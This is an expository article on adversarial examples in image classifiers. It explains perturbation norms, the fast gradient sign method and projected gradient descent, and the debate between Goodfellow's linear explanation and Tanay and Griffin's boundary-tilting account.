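# The linear explanation of adversarial examples and its critics

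## Adversarial examples and how small changes are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while a person would still label it as before. The change to an image can be as small as one brightness level per pixel, and the model may still give its wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013 and have argued about its cause ever since. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the output if they all push it the same way. Tanay and Griffin (2016) rejected this explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* and attributed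 the effect to how close the boundary between two classes lies to the data. Later accounts draw on both explanations. Much of the dispute depends on the meanings of "small" and "linear", which both have exact definitions.

### Classifiers, scores and boundaries

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of d pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss measures how wrong the network is on an example with correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. This is near zero when that probability is close to one, and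 grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, and an input's margin is its distance to that boundary. Some works, such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, instead use "margin" for the score gap, which is the correct class's score minus a rival's. An input can have a large score gap and still lie very close to the boundary if the scores change quickly with the input.

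An attack adds a perturbation δ to x. The point x + δ is an adversarial example if the size of δ is at most a perturbation budget ε and the classifier's answer differs from y. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as robust at x if no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. In this formal version, the budget replaces the condition that a person "would still label it as before", so ε has to be small enough that nobody would relabel the image.

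### Measuring the size of a change

Digital images usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and each step is called a gray level. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes a gray level 1/255, or about 0.004. Qin and colleagues use a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Under this budget, each pixel value can change by up to four gray levels in either direction, independently of the others.

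A budget in the max norm limits the largest change to any single pixel value. The main alternative is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a four-pixel image, raising every pixel by one gray level gives a max norm of 1 and a Euclidean norm of √4 = 2. Raising only one pixel, by two gray levels, gives the same Euclidean norm but doubles the max norm to 2.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the max norm because of how images are stored. An 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than one gray level, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that precision. Tanay and Griffin call the choice reasonable but arbitrary, since changing one corner pixel by ε and changing every pixel by ε have the same max norm but look quite different to a viewer. They use the Euclidean norm. Neither norm models human vision well, and a result under one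 does not automatically hold under the other.

When every pixel value changes by the same amount, image size affects the Euclidean norm but not the max norm. The max norm equals that amount, while the Euclidean norm is that amount times √d, where d is the number of pixel values. Changing every pixel of a 28×28 grayscale digit (784 values) by one gray level gives a Euclidean norm of 28 gray levels. The same change to every value in a 224×224 color photograph (150,528 values) gives about 388 gray levels, or 1.52 on the 0-to-1 scale. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) use this conversion in *How Local Is Local Enough?*. Spread evenly over the small digit, a norm of 1.52 would allow a change of nearly 14 gray levels per pixel. A fixed Euclidean budget therefore allows less change per pixel as resolution rises. To keep comparisons fair, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018),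 in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, multiply the per-pixel budget by d^(1/p) for a general p-norm (the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the changes), which is √d for the Euclidean norm.

### The input gradient and the dual norm

How much damage can a perturbation do within its budget? The input gradient gives a first estimate. It is the list g of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value, one number per pixel value, and each says how fast the loss rises as that value alone increases. (One can equally take the gradient of a class score.) The first-order Taylor expansion uses these slopes to predict the loss nearby:

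L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The error of this prediction shrinks faster than δ, so the prediction is very accurate when δ is small enough. We cannot determine from the formula alone how small δ must be.

Under a max-norm budget the attacker can choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and +ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. Adding up the terms, the largest predicted rise in the loss is

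ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

If the Euclidean norm of δ is limited to ε, the predicted rise is largest when δ points in the same direction as g, and this maximum is ε times the Euclidean norm of g. For example, with g = (3, −1, 2, −2) and ε = 0.1, the best δ under a max-norm limit is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which gives a predicted rise of 0.8. Under the Euclidean limit, the largest predicted rise is 0.1 × √18, or about 0.42.

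Every norm has a dual norm, and the largest first-order increase in the loss from a perturbation of norm at most ε is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. For a general p-norm, the dual is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which *From Approximation to Emergence* derives from Hölder's inequality. "Gradient size" here means the gradient measured in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation.

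The dual norm appears because the attacker fits the perturbation to the gradient, coordinate by coordinate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that in random noise, the contributions of the pixels largely cancel. If all d entries of the gradient have the same magnitude a, the fitted perturbation raises the loss by εda, while random changes of ±ε typically move it by only ε√d·a, in either direction. The ratio between the two is √d, which is about 388 for a 224×224 color photograph.

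Two common attacks use this calculation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient, in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller gradient steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the input back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the basis of adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current state.

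### Steep and straight are different properties

The linear explanation involves two properties of a network's response that are easy to confuse. Gradient size is how steep the response is at a given input, while local linearity is how far from that input the first-order prediction stays accurate. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves, so high curvature means poor local linearity.

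To illustrate the difference, suppose a model takes a single input x and answers "yes" whenever its score s(x) is positive. The input is x = 0.5, the correct answer is "yes", and x may change by at most 0.1.

If s(x) = 1 + 20(x − 0.5), the score at the input x = 0.5 is 1. Moving to x = 0.4 lowers the score to −1 and flips the answer, since the boundary is only 0.05 away. If instead s(x) = 1 + 2(x − 0.5), the score at the input is again 1, but moving to x = 0.4 lowers it only to 0.8. The boundary is now 0.5 away, and no attack within the budget can succeed. Both graphs are straight lines, yet the second model is robust, so linearity alone does not produce adversarial examples.

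Steepness matters only relative to the score gap, though. Multiplying a score by ten makes its graph ten times steeper but doesn't change any of the model's answers. For a linear two-class model with score w·x + b, the margin is exactly the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of w, so the factor of ten cancels and the margin stays the same.

If the score is instead a curve, s(x) = 1 − 200(x − 0.5)², its slope at x = 0.5 is zero, so a first-order approximation predicts that a small change in x will leave the score unchanged. But the score falls from 1 at x = 0.5 to −1 at both 0.4 and 0.6, so there are adversarial examples on either side. An attack that starts at 0.5 and follows the gradient can't find them, because a zero gradient gives no direction to move in. This is a simple example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become uninformative, so gradient attacks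 fail even though adversarial examples remain.

Qin and colleagues put steepness and straightness into one inequality. They define γ as the largest error that the first-order prediction of the loss makes anywhere within the budget. Then for every allowed δ,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ

The first term on the right is at most ε times the size of the gradient, and γ measures how far the loss departs from local linearity. If both are small, no attack within the budget can change the loss much. A small γ alone guarantees only that the gradient accurately predicts the change in the loss, which may still be large.

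Whether a model looks linear also depends on which output one measures. A linear classifier's scores change linearly with its input, but its cross-entropy loss is curved because it applies exponentials and a logarithm to those scores.

### Why ReLU networks are piecewise linear

Much of the intuition that networks are "linear" comes from their most familiar building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies the ReLU. As long as no neuron switches between on (positive output) and off (zero output), the whole network is exactly linear, because combining weighted sums gives another weighted sum. When the input moves far enough to switch a neuron, a different linear function applies. The input space therefore consists of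 flat-sided regions with one linear function on each.

This argument doesn't determine the size of the pieces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe two extremes. A network with all its weights and constants at zero has a single piece, while a known construction produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 neurons, so 34 neurons are enough for 1,024 teeth. The sawtooth is piecewise linear, but it looks nothing like a line at any scale wider than a tooth. Ordinary networks are far from this extreme, since small perturbations of the sawtooth network's weights destroy most of its pieces. In small networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the distance from an input to the nearest edge of its piece stayed between roughly 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons.

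Even the size of the pieces is not enough to determine how locally linear a network is. The gradient may change sharply at the first edge, or it may change so little between pieces that the linear prediction holds across many of them. Local linearity therefore has to be measured. Szymkowiak and colleagues find that trained image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features) typically depart from their linear prediction before the change reaches one gray level.

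### The 2013 discovery and the pockets conjecture

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial examples in deep networks. They used a general-purpose optimizer and the network's gradients to search for the smallest Euclidean change to an image that would make the network return a chosen wrong label. On AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the changes had an average root mean square of 0.0065 per pixel value on a 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two gray levels.

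On handwritten digits, the network still classified 51% of images correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. The adversarial images often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different architecture or training data, an effect now called transfer.

The networks did well on new images and tolerated heavy noise, yet almost every image had an adversarial example very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy rare "pockets" of the input space. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near every test image. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, but a real number drawn at random is irrational with probability one. Tanay and Griffin turn the analogy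 into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. It errs on a randomly drawn number with probability zero, yet every number it classifies correctly has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it.

The picture cannot be literally true of a neural network. The network's scores vary continuously, so any input that it classifies correctly with a positive score gap is surrounded by a small ball in which it makes no mistakes. The conjecture also lacks a mechanism, even if it is read loosely to mean that errors are rare but near. Tanay and Griffin ask why training would produce such a strange rule, and the only answer offered in 2013 was that deep networks are highly nonlinear.

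The 2013 paper also contained evidence that fit poorly with the pocket explanation. Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples for linear classifiers, which have no pockets because each class occupies a single region with flat sides. The result on random noise doesn't require pockets either. If the boundary is flat, a step aimed straight at it moves a 784-pixel digit about 28 times as far toward it as a random step of the same length typically does. Goodfellow and colleagues started from the linear case. When they moved an image along its gradient-sign direction, they found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches, "not in fine pockets", and concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches.

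## The linear explanation of 2014

Arithmetic shows that a linear model with many inputs can respond strongly to a change that is tiny in each input. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that small changes may fool deep networks for the same reason. The explanation depends on whether trained networks behave enough like linear models, and their 2014 paper introduced the fast gradient sign method to test this empirically.

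### Many small changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is the dot product w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score becomes w·x + w·η, and the whole effect of the attack lies in w·η. The gradient of this score is w itself, so the best perturbation under a max-norm budget is η = ε·sign(w). (The 2014 paper prints this without the ε, which Tanay and Griffin restore.) The score then grows by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which for n inputs with a mean absolute weight m is

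ε × m × n

A 224×224 color photograph has n = 150,528 input values. If m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, each input adds 0.00007 to the score on average, for a total of about 10.5. The attacker can lower the score by the same amount by reversing the sign of every change. In a two-class model that converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a drop from 5 to −5.5 reduces the probability of the correct class from 99.3% to 0.4%.

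Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If every weight has size 0.01 and the sign of each change is chosen at random, the score typically moves by about 0.027, and the probability stays at 99.3%. This movement is smaller than the adversarial one by the factor of √n given earlier.

The number of inputs matters because each one adds a term to the sum, while the max norm of η stays at ε. On a 784-pixel digit with the same mean weight, an ε of 0.007 moves the score by only 0.055. To move it by 10.5, the attacker would have to change every pixel by 1.34, more than the full range from black to white on a 0-to-1 scale.

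This comparison holds the mean weight fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the change "can grow linearly with n", but it does so only if the weights don't shrink as inputs are added. They might well shrink, since each pixel of a larger image carries less of the evidence. The formula also leaves out the score gap that the attacker has to overcome. A change of 10.5 would flip the classification if the gap were 5, but not if it were 50. So the arithmetic shows that a linear model can be vulnerable to tiny changes, but not that every linear model with many inputs is.

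### Image precision and "accidental steganography"

The 2014 paper chose the max norm because image files have limited precision, and it uses the same fact to show that the model's response is an error. When the classes are well separated, a classifier should give x and x + η the same label if every element of η is too small for an 8-bit file to record. But a linear model responds to each of these changes in proportion to the corresponding weight, and 150,528 negligible responses can add up to a large one.

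The premise is slightly overstated, because a pattern spread over many pixels can carry information that no single pixel records. For example, the average brightness of a large noisy patch can show a shift of half a gray level, because the shift changes how many pixels round up. But in practice this hardly justifies classifying the two images differently, since a person sees the same object in both.

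Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a photograph. Here it is accidental because nobody designed the model to receive a hidden message. A linear model's score depends only on the part of the input that lines up with its weights, even if the rest of the input is much stronger. Suppose a model has four pixels and the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). The image (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) has an obvious bright half and dark half, yet its score is zero. Adding the faint pattern (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) raises the score to 0.2.

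Unlike the pockets conjecture, the argument also covers softmax regression, the linear classifier for several classes that the 2013 experiments had fooled.

### From linear models to networks

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks, though not linear, are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". In their view, the property that makes networks trainable also makes them easy to fool. Gradient descent works poorly on a unit whose response has gone flat, because there is no slope to follow. Designers therefore prefer units that behave linearly over wide ranges, such as the ReLU and the maxout unit, which computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. The LSTM, a network for sequences, passes information along a nearly linear path for the same reason. Even the older sigmoid unit, whose S-shaped response flattens at both ends, trains well only if the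 designer keeps it mostly in its steep middle part.

A network has no single weight vector to align a perturbation with. It does have an input gradient at each point, and the first-order approximation of the loss is a linear function whose weights are the entries of that gradient. Putting the gradient in place of w gives the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient, so the attack takes far less computation than the optimizer search of 2013. For logistic regression, the linear two-class model, FGSM gives exactly the worst perturbation within the budget.

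The 2014 paper reports these results on standard test sets:

| Model | Images | ε | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The linear model made the most mistakes, but the deep networks were more confident in theirs.

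These budgets are much larger than the precision argument allows. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 gray levels. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially binary, "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, adds that, leaving out the 1s, the closest two MNIST digits from different classes are 0.76 apart in the max norm, so a change of 0.25 cannot turn one into the other. In the Euclidean norm, however, changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 moves an image a distance of 7, whereas the closest 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values.

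The paper's best-known example stays within the limits of image precision. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from Google, classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence and, after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. It classified the perturbation alone, which looks like colored static, as a nematode with 8.2% confidence, so it had not simply recognized a gibbon in the pattern. According to the paper, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. That is consistent with inputs from −1 to 1, where one gray level is 2/255, or about 0.0078. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a popular article on misconceptions about the subject, Goodfellow explains that the attack altered the 32-bit numbers fed to the network and left the published 8-bit picture unchanged.

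The panda is a single image, and the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet. A later survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), cites FGSM error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet images for every ε from 2 to 32. The error rate hardly changed across that range, although a linear response would make the attack sixteen times as strong at ε = 32 as at ε = 2.

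### Why FGSM's success counted as evidence

FGSM measures the slope of the loss at one point and then takes a full-size step without checking the slope again. If the loss curved sharply within that distance, the initial slope would be a poor guide to the loss at the end, and the step would often miss. If adversarial examples lay only in tiny pockets, a network should be especially hard to attack this way, because nothing would guide the step into one. The step nearly always succeeded on MNIST, which was a surprise for anyone who thought of networks as wildly nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such "simple, cheap algorithms" as evidence for their interpretation. They also found that rotating the input by a small angle toward the gradient reliably produced adversarial examples, so the result did not depend on taking the gradient's sign.

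This evidence persuaded many readers. Tanay and Griffin, who rejected the linear explanation, described it in 2016 as "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) attributes its lasting popularity to how well FGSM works. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) still lists it among the most widely accepted explanations.

Yet the attack can succeed even when the linear approximation is poor. The attacker only needs the loss to rise enough to change the network's answer, whether or not the rise matches the first-order prediction. If the approximation predicts a rise of 10 and a rise of 2 is enough, the actual rise can be a quarter of the prediction and the image will still fool the network. A larger perturbation budget makes such a margin more likely.

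The 2019 paper *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tested a strict version of the hypothesis by computing exactly where a piecewise linear network changes from one linear piece to the next along a straight path. The original images and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The result does rule out a response that is exactly linear from the original image to the adversarial one, but the 2014 paper had already described the response as piecewise linear. Counting the pieces also does not show how much the slope changes from one to the next.

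A more direct objection is that multi-step attacks such as PGD fool networks more often than the single-step FGSM does. If the loss were exactly linear, the extra steps would not help, because the gradient would never change. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) infers that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at the intermediate scale of a whole perturbation, though they may be at the scale of a single small step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls the linear theory foundational but cites the advantage of multi-step attacks as evidence against it.

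### Broad regions instead of pockets

If a network's response is close to linear, a perturbation causes an error as long as it has a positive dot product with the gradient and is large enough. The linear explanation therefore predicts that adversarial examples fill broad regions that span many directions.

The 2014 paper supports this with a plot of class scores against ε. Goodfellow and colleagues took a handwritten 4, computed its gradient-sign direction, and moved the image forward and backward along that line. At each position, they plotted the ten scores that a maxout network feeds into its softmax function. The scores formed long, nearly straight lines. The score for "4" was highest only in a narrow zone around the original image, and outside it the network gave the same wrong answers over wide ranges of ε. At the extremes, the images no longer looked like digits and the scores were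 very large.

Some of this straightness was inevitable, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction and has only finitely many pieces along any line. Beyond the last change of piece, the scores must follow exactly straight lines. A plot that runs far past the data will therefore look linear for any such network, however the scores behave under small perturbations. Goodfellow shows a similar plot for a picture of a car, scaling the perturbation from −10 to 10, and says that the scores behave linearly "far from the data". The plot is good evidence about extrapolation but weaker evidence about the first few gray levels, where adversarial examples in the strict sense lie. The long stretches of wrong answers do count against the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets, because a pocket would appear as only a short stretch of wrong answers along this line.

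A linear model's scores grow with distance from the data, so it should often be confident about meaningless inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to classifiers trained on MNIST, counting an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%, and softmax regression erred on 59.8%. These "rubbish class" inputs show how networks behave far from the data, but they bear only indirectly on adversarial examples, which are small changes to real inputs.

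Later experiments explored more than one direction in input space. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces the church-window plots that Warde-Farley and Goodfellow published in 2016. Each plot takes a CIFAR-10 photograph and maps the predicted class on a flat slice of input space, with the gradient direction along one axis and a random perpendicular direction along the other. In most plots, a roughly straight edge separates the correct class from a wrong one. This shows only that the boundary is flat on that slice, and a boundary can be flat even if the scores on either side are curved. A straight edge is also equally consistent with adversarial examples being caused by the boundary's position or by the network's linearity.

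Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, including Goodfellow, calculated in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) how many mutually perpendicular directions can lead to an adversarial example if the model responds linearly. If moving along the gradient crosses the decision boundary after a fraction α of a Euclidean budget, then up to 1/α² such directions cross it within the full budget, as long as the input has that many dimensions. For example, if the gradient direction needs a fifth of the budget, up to 25 perpendicular directions cross the boundary.

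They used this construction to attack a fully connected network trained on MNIST, and found an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image that fooled it. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the network 99% of the time, so the space between them was adversarial too. For a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, they found about 15 directions, and 80% of the mixtures worked. They limited perturbations to a Euclidean norm of 5, which is again more than the distance between the closest images of a 4 and a 9, and a smaller limit would leave fewer directions. Still, if adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, random mixtures would not succeed so often.

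### Tests of rival explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues also considered an alternative explanation, that networks are vulnerable because standard classifiers learn only to tell classes apart. A generative model learns what the data look like, so it might distinguish altered images from real digits. They tested this idea on a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that also classifies MNIST digits with an error rate of only 0.88%. They chose it because the attack could use the gradients of the generative model itself. Other generative models needed a separate, ordinary classifier on top, and an attack might have fooled only that classifier. With ε = 0.25, the model misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial images. They concluded that being generative is not enough by itself to make a model resistant, although some other form of generative training might help.

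Another possibility was that each network has its own quirks, which averaging many networks would cancel out. The test used an ensemble of twelve maxout networks that differed in their random starting weights and in the random choices made during training. At ε = 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on FGSM images aimed at the whole ensemble and 87.9% on images aimed at only one member. Averaging therefore gave almost no protection even against attacks on a single member, so the networks must share the weakness. This rules out accidents of a single training run as the main cause. But all twelve networks had the same architecture and training data, and the experiment leaves open whether the shared weakness comes from linearity, the data or the training objective.

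Training on noisy images didn't help either. A maxout network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. When the researchers randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel during training, the error rate was 86.2%, and with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε it was 90.4%. The linear picture explains this well, because random noise almost never produces the aligned perturbation that an attacker would choose. In the same paper, training on FGSM images reduced the error considerably.

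### Six separate claims

Readers often treat the linear explanation as a single thesis that stands or falls with FGSM. The 2014 paper makes at least six claims, which need different evidence:

- Linear behavior in a high-dimensional space is sufficient to produce adversarial examples.
- Linearity is the primary cause of adversarial examples in neural networks.
- A large number of inputs drives the effect.
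- The direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches.
- Less linear models would resist attack.
- Different models share adversarial examples because they all resemble the same linear classifier.

The dot-product argument supports the claim that linearity is sufficient for adversarial examples, given large enough weights and a small enough gap between class scores. Softmax regression is an actual case, with a 99.9% error rate on adversarial examples. FGSM's success on deep networks also shows that a perturbation designed for a linear model is often enough to fool a nonlinear one.

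FGSM's success doesn't establish that linearity is the primary cause. The method should work on any network whose boundary lies close to the data, provided that the gradient points roughly toward the boundary, and the success rate alone doesn't explain why the boundary is so close. A small change can flip the answer only if the response is steep relative to the score gap. Straightness makes the steep direction easy to find. Separating the effects of steepness and straightness would require comparing networks that are equally steep but differ in how straight they are, and the 2014 paper doesn't make this comparison.

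Some vulnerable models are hardly linear. Goodfellow's 2016 lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* lists decision trees among the models that adversarial examples affect. A decision tree gives the same answer throughout each box-shaped region of input space, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the εmn sum does not apply to it. At least some adversarial examples must therefore have another source.

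The FGSM results also provide little evidence of how the number of inputs affects vulnerability to adversarial examples. MNIST images have 784 input values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, but the two experiments also differed in network, preprocessing and ε. Testing that effect would require changing the image size while keeping the task the same.

The evidence about direction is better but incomplete. The score plot shows that one direction works over a wide range of distances from one image. Goodfellow and colleagues infer from this that a perturbation should also carry over from one clean image to another. This is true of a linear two-class model, because the best perturbation depends only on the weights and on which class the attacker wants to leave. But FGSM computes a new gradient for every image, so its success does not show that a deep network has one direction that works across images.

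FGSM's success against nearly linear models does not test the prediction about less linear ones. For that, the 2014 paper offers radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near a particular point and which lost most of their confidence when fooled. The researchers also tried to build deeper models with enough quadratic behavior to resist attack, but these had high error on the training data. The 2016 lecture listed "various non-linear units" among failed defenses, which suggests that swapping in a less linear unit does not solve the problem.

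An attack on one network also cannot explain why the same image fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues separately tested whether different models make the same mistakes, and wrote that the linear hypothesis does not explain all the mistakes that models share. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) observes that there was still little evidence for the hypothesis on large networks.

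### How the authors later qualified the claim

The abstract of the 2014 paper calls linearity the "primary cause" of the vulnerability. Goodfellow's later popular article on misconceptions makes a weaker claim, that overconfident linear extrapolation explains "many of the mistakes" on adversarial and rubbish inputs. The 2016 lecture and slides by Goodfellow (2017) both contrast adversarial examples from overfitting with adversarial examples from "excessive linearity". *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports another later remark by Goodfellow, that adversarial perturbations probably point toward the center of a different class. This remark concerns the arrangement of the data, which the εmn formula leaves out.

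Tramèr and colleagues reaffirmed the linear view in 2017, but applied it to "out-of-sample data", meaning inputs unlike those the network trained on. They also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, which shows that two models can both be vulnerable without failing on the same images.

The tone changed most clearly in 2018, when Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, wrote in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that the cause was "still poorly understood" and that researchers had reached no consensus. They called excessive linearity "one common hypothesis" among several and investigated another, that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of the data and a small rate of ordinary errors. Goodfellow kept the linear account of transfer, however. The 2018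 lecture illustrates it with two logistic regression models that learned similar weights from different sets of 3s and 7s, and so would have similar adversarial examples.

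## The boundary tilting account

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed an explanation for why the decision boundary lies so close to ordinary images, which FGSM's success doesn't explain. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. For example, the corner pixels of an MNIST digit are almost always black, and neighboring pixels tend to be about equally bright. Real images therefore lie on or near a sheet, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the input space. Training images determine where the boundary cuts this sheet, but they hardly constrain how it continues beyond the sheet, because there is nothing to classify there.

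If the boundary tilts toward the sheet on which the data lie, it stays close to the data over a long distance. A short step off the sheet then takes an image across the boundary, even if the two classes are far apart along the sheet. Random noise of the same size seldom does this, because little of it points toward the boundary.

On the boundary tilting account, linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. The account applies to curved boundaries as well as flat ones, and a linear classifier may have no adversarial examples if its boundary is perpendicular to the surface on which the data lie.

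### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin constructed such a case from two classes of 100×100 images. In both classes the left half is noise, with each pixel drawn at random between 0 and 1. The right half is all black (0) in one class and all white (1) in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 5,000 images of each class. A linear SVM places a flat boundary where it leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. The trained SVM separated the training images perfectly and made no mistakes on new ones. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and nearly equal across the right half.

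An attacker who follows this classifier's gradient can only brighten or darken the right half of the image. If that half starts black, it is mid-gray when the image reaches the boundary, and a person would also place the image between the two classes. Moving the same distance again turns the right half white, which makes the image a real member of the other class.

This model is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet tiny changes to an image barely affect its score. If each of the 5,000 weights on the right equals 1, a change of 0.007 per pixel moves the score by 35, but an image's score starts 2,500 away from the boundary. The εmn formula correctly predicts the change in score, but the gap is much larger because every pixel with a nonzero weight also provides evidence about the class.

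The toy problem contradicts the 2014 paper's claim that linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces "is sufficient" to cause adversarial examples, but not its more cautious statement that a linear model "can have" them if it has enough inputs. Tanay and Griffin admitted that their example was artificial, but objected that the linear explanation doesn't predict which sets of images will be affected. They also used enlarged MNIST digits to dispute the role of dimension.

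They also doubted that the linear classifiers of 2014 suffered from the same problem as GoogLeNet. The fine-grained perturbation added to the panda is invisible, whereas the perturbations that fool logistic regression on 3s and 7s are easy to see and consist mostly of broad strokes that resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. A classifier that compares images with these two averages will naturally change its answer when someone adds one average and subtracts the other. Goodfellow and colleagues had found this pattern unrecognizable. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) attributes this partly to FGSM, since taking the sign gives full strength to border pixels whose weights are almost zero.

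### Mirror images and the deviation angle

At what point does a perturbed image stop being an adversarial example and become a fair member of the other class? A small fixed budget avoids the question, but the budgets on MNIST were not small. Tanay and Griffin answered it for linear classifiers with a reflection. Let c be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and d(x) the signed distance from x to the boundary. The mirror image of x is

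m(x) = x − 2d(x)c

Reflecting an image in the classifier's boundary gives the nearest image with exactly the opposite score, so the classifier is as confident about the reflection as about the original. Under the boundary tilting account, a classifier has no adversarial examples if reflecting either class in the boundary gives exactly the other class. The toy problem passes this test, but few real classes will, so a graded measure is more useful. Such a measure needs a baseline.

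The baseline is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean image is closer. Its boundary is flat and crosses the line between the two means at the midpoint, at a right angle. Only this flat boundary can pass the mirror test, because reflecting a class also reflects its mean. The deviation angle δ of another linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier.

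To measure the strength of the adversarial examples, Tanay and Griffin reflect one class mean, i, and compare the result with i and with the other mean, j:

strength = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ )

The strength is an angle, which is zero if the reflection of i lands on j and approaches 90 degrees if the reflection stays close to i. In the second case, a tiny step from i is enough to change the answer.

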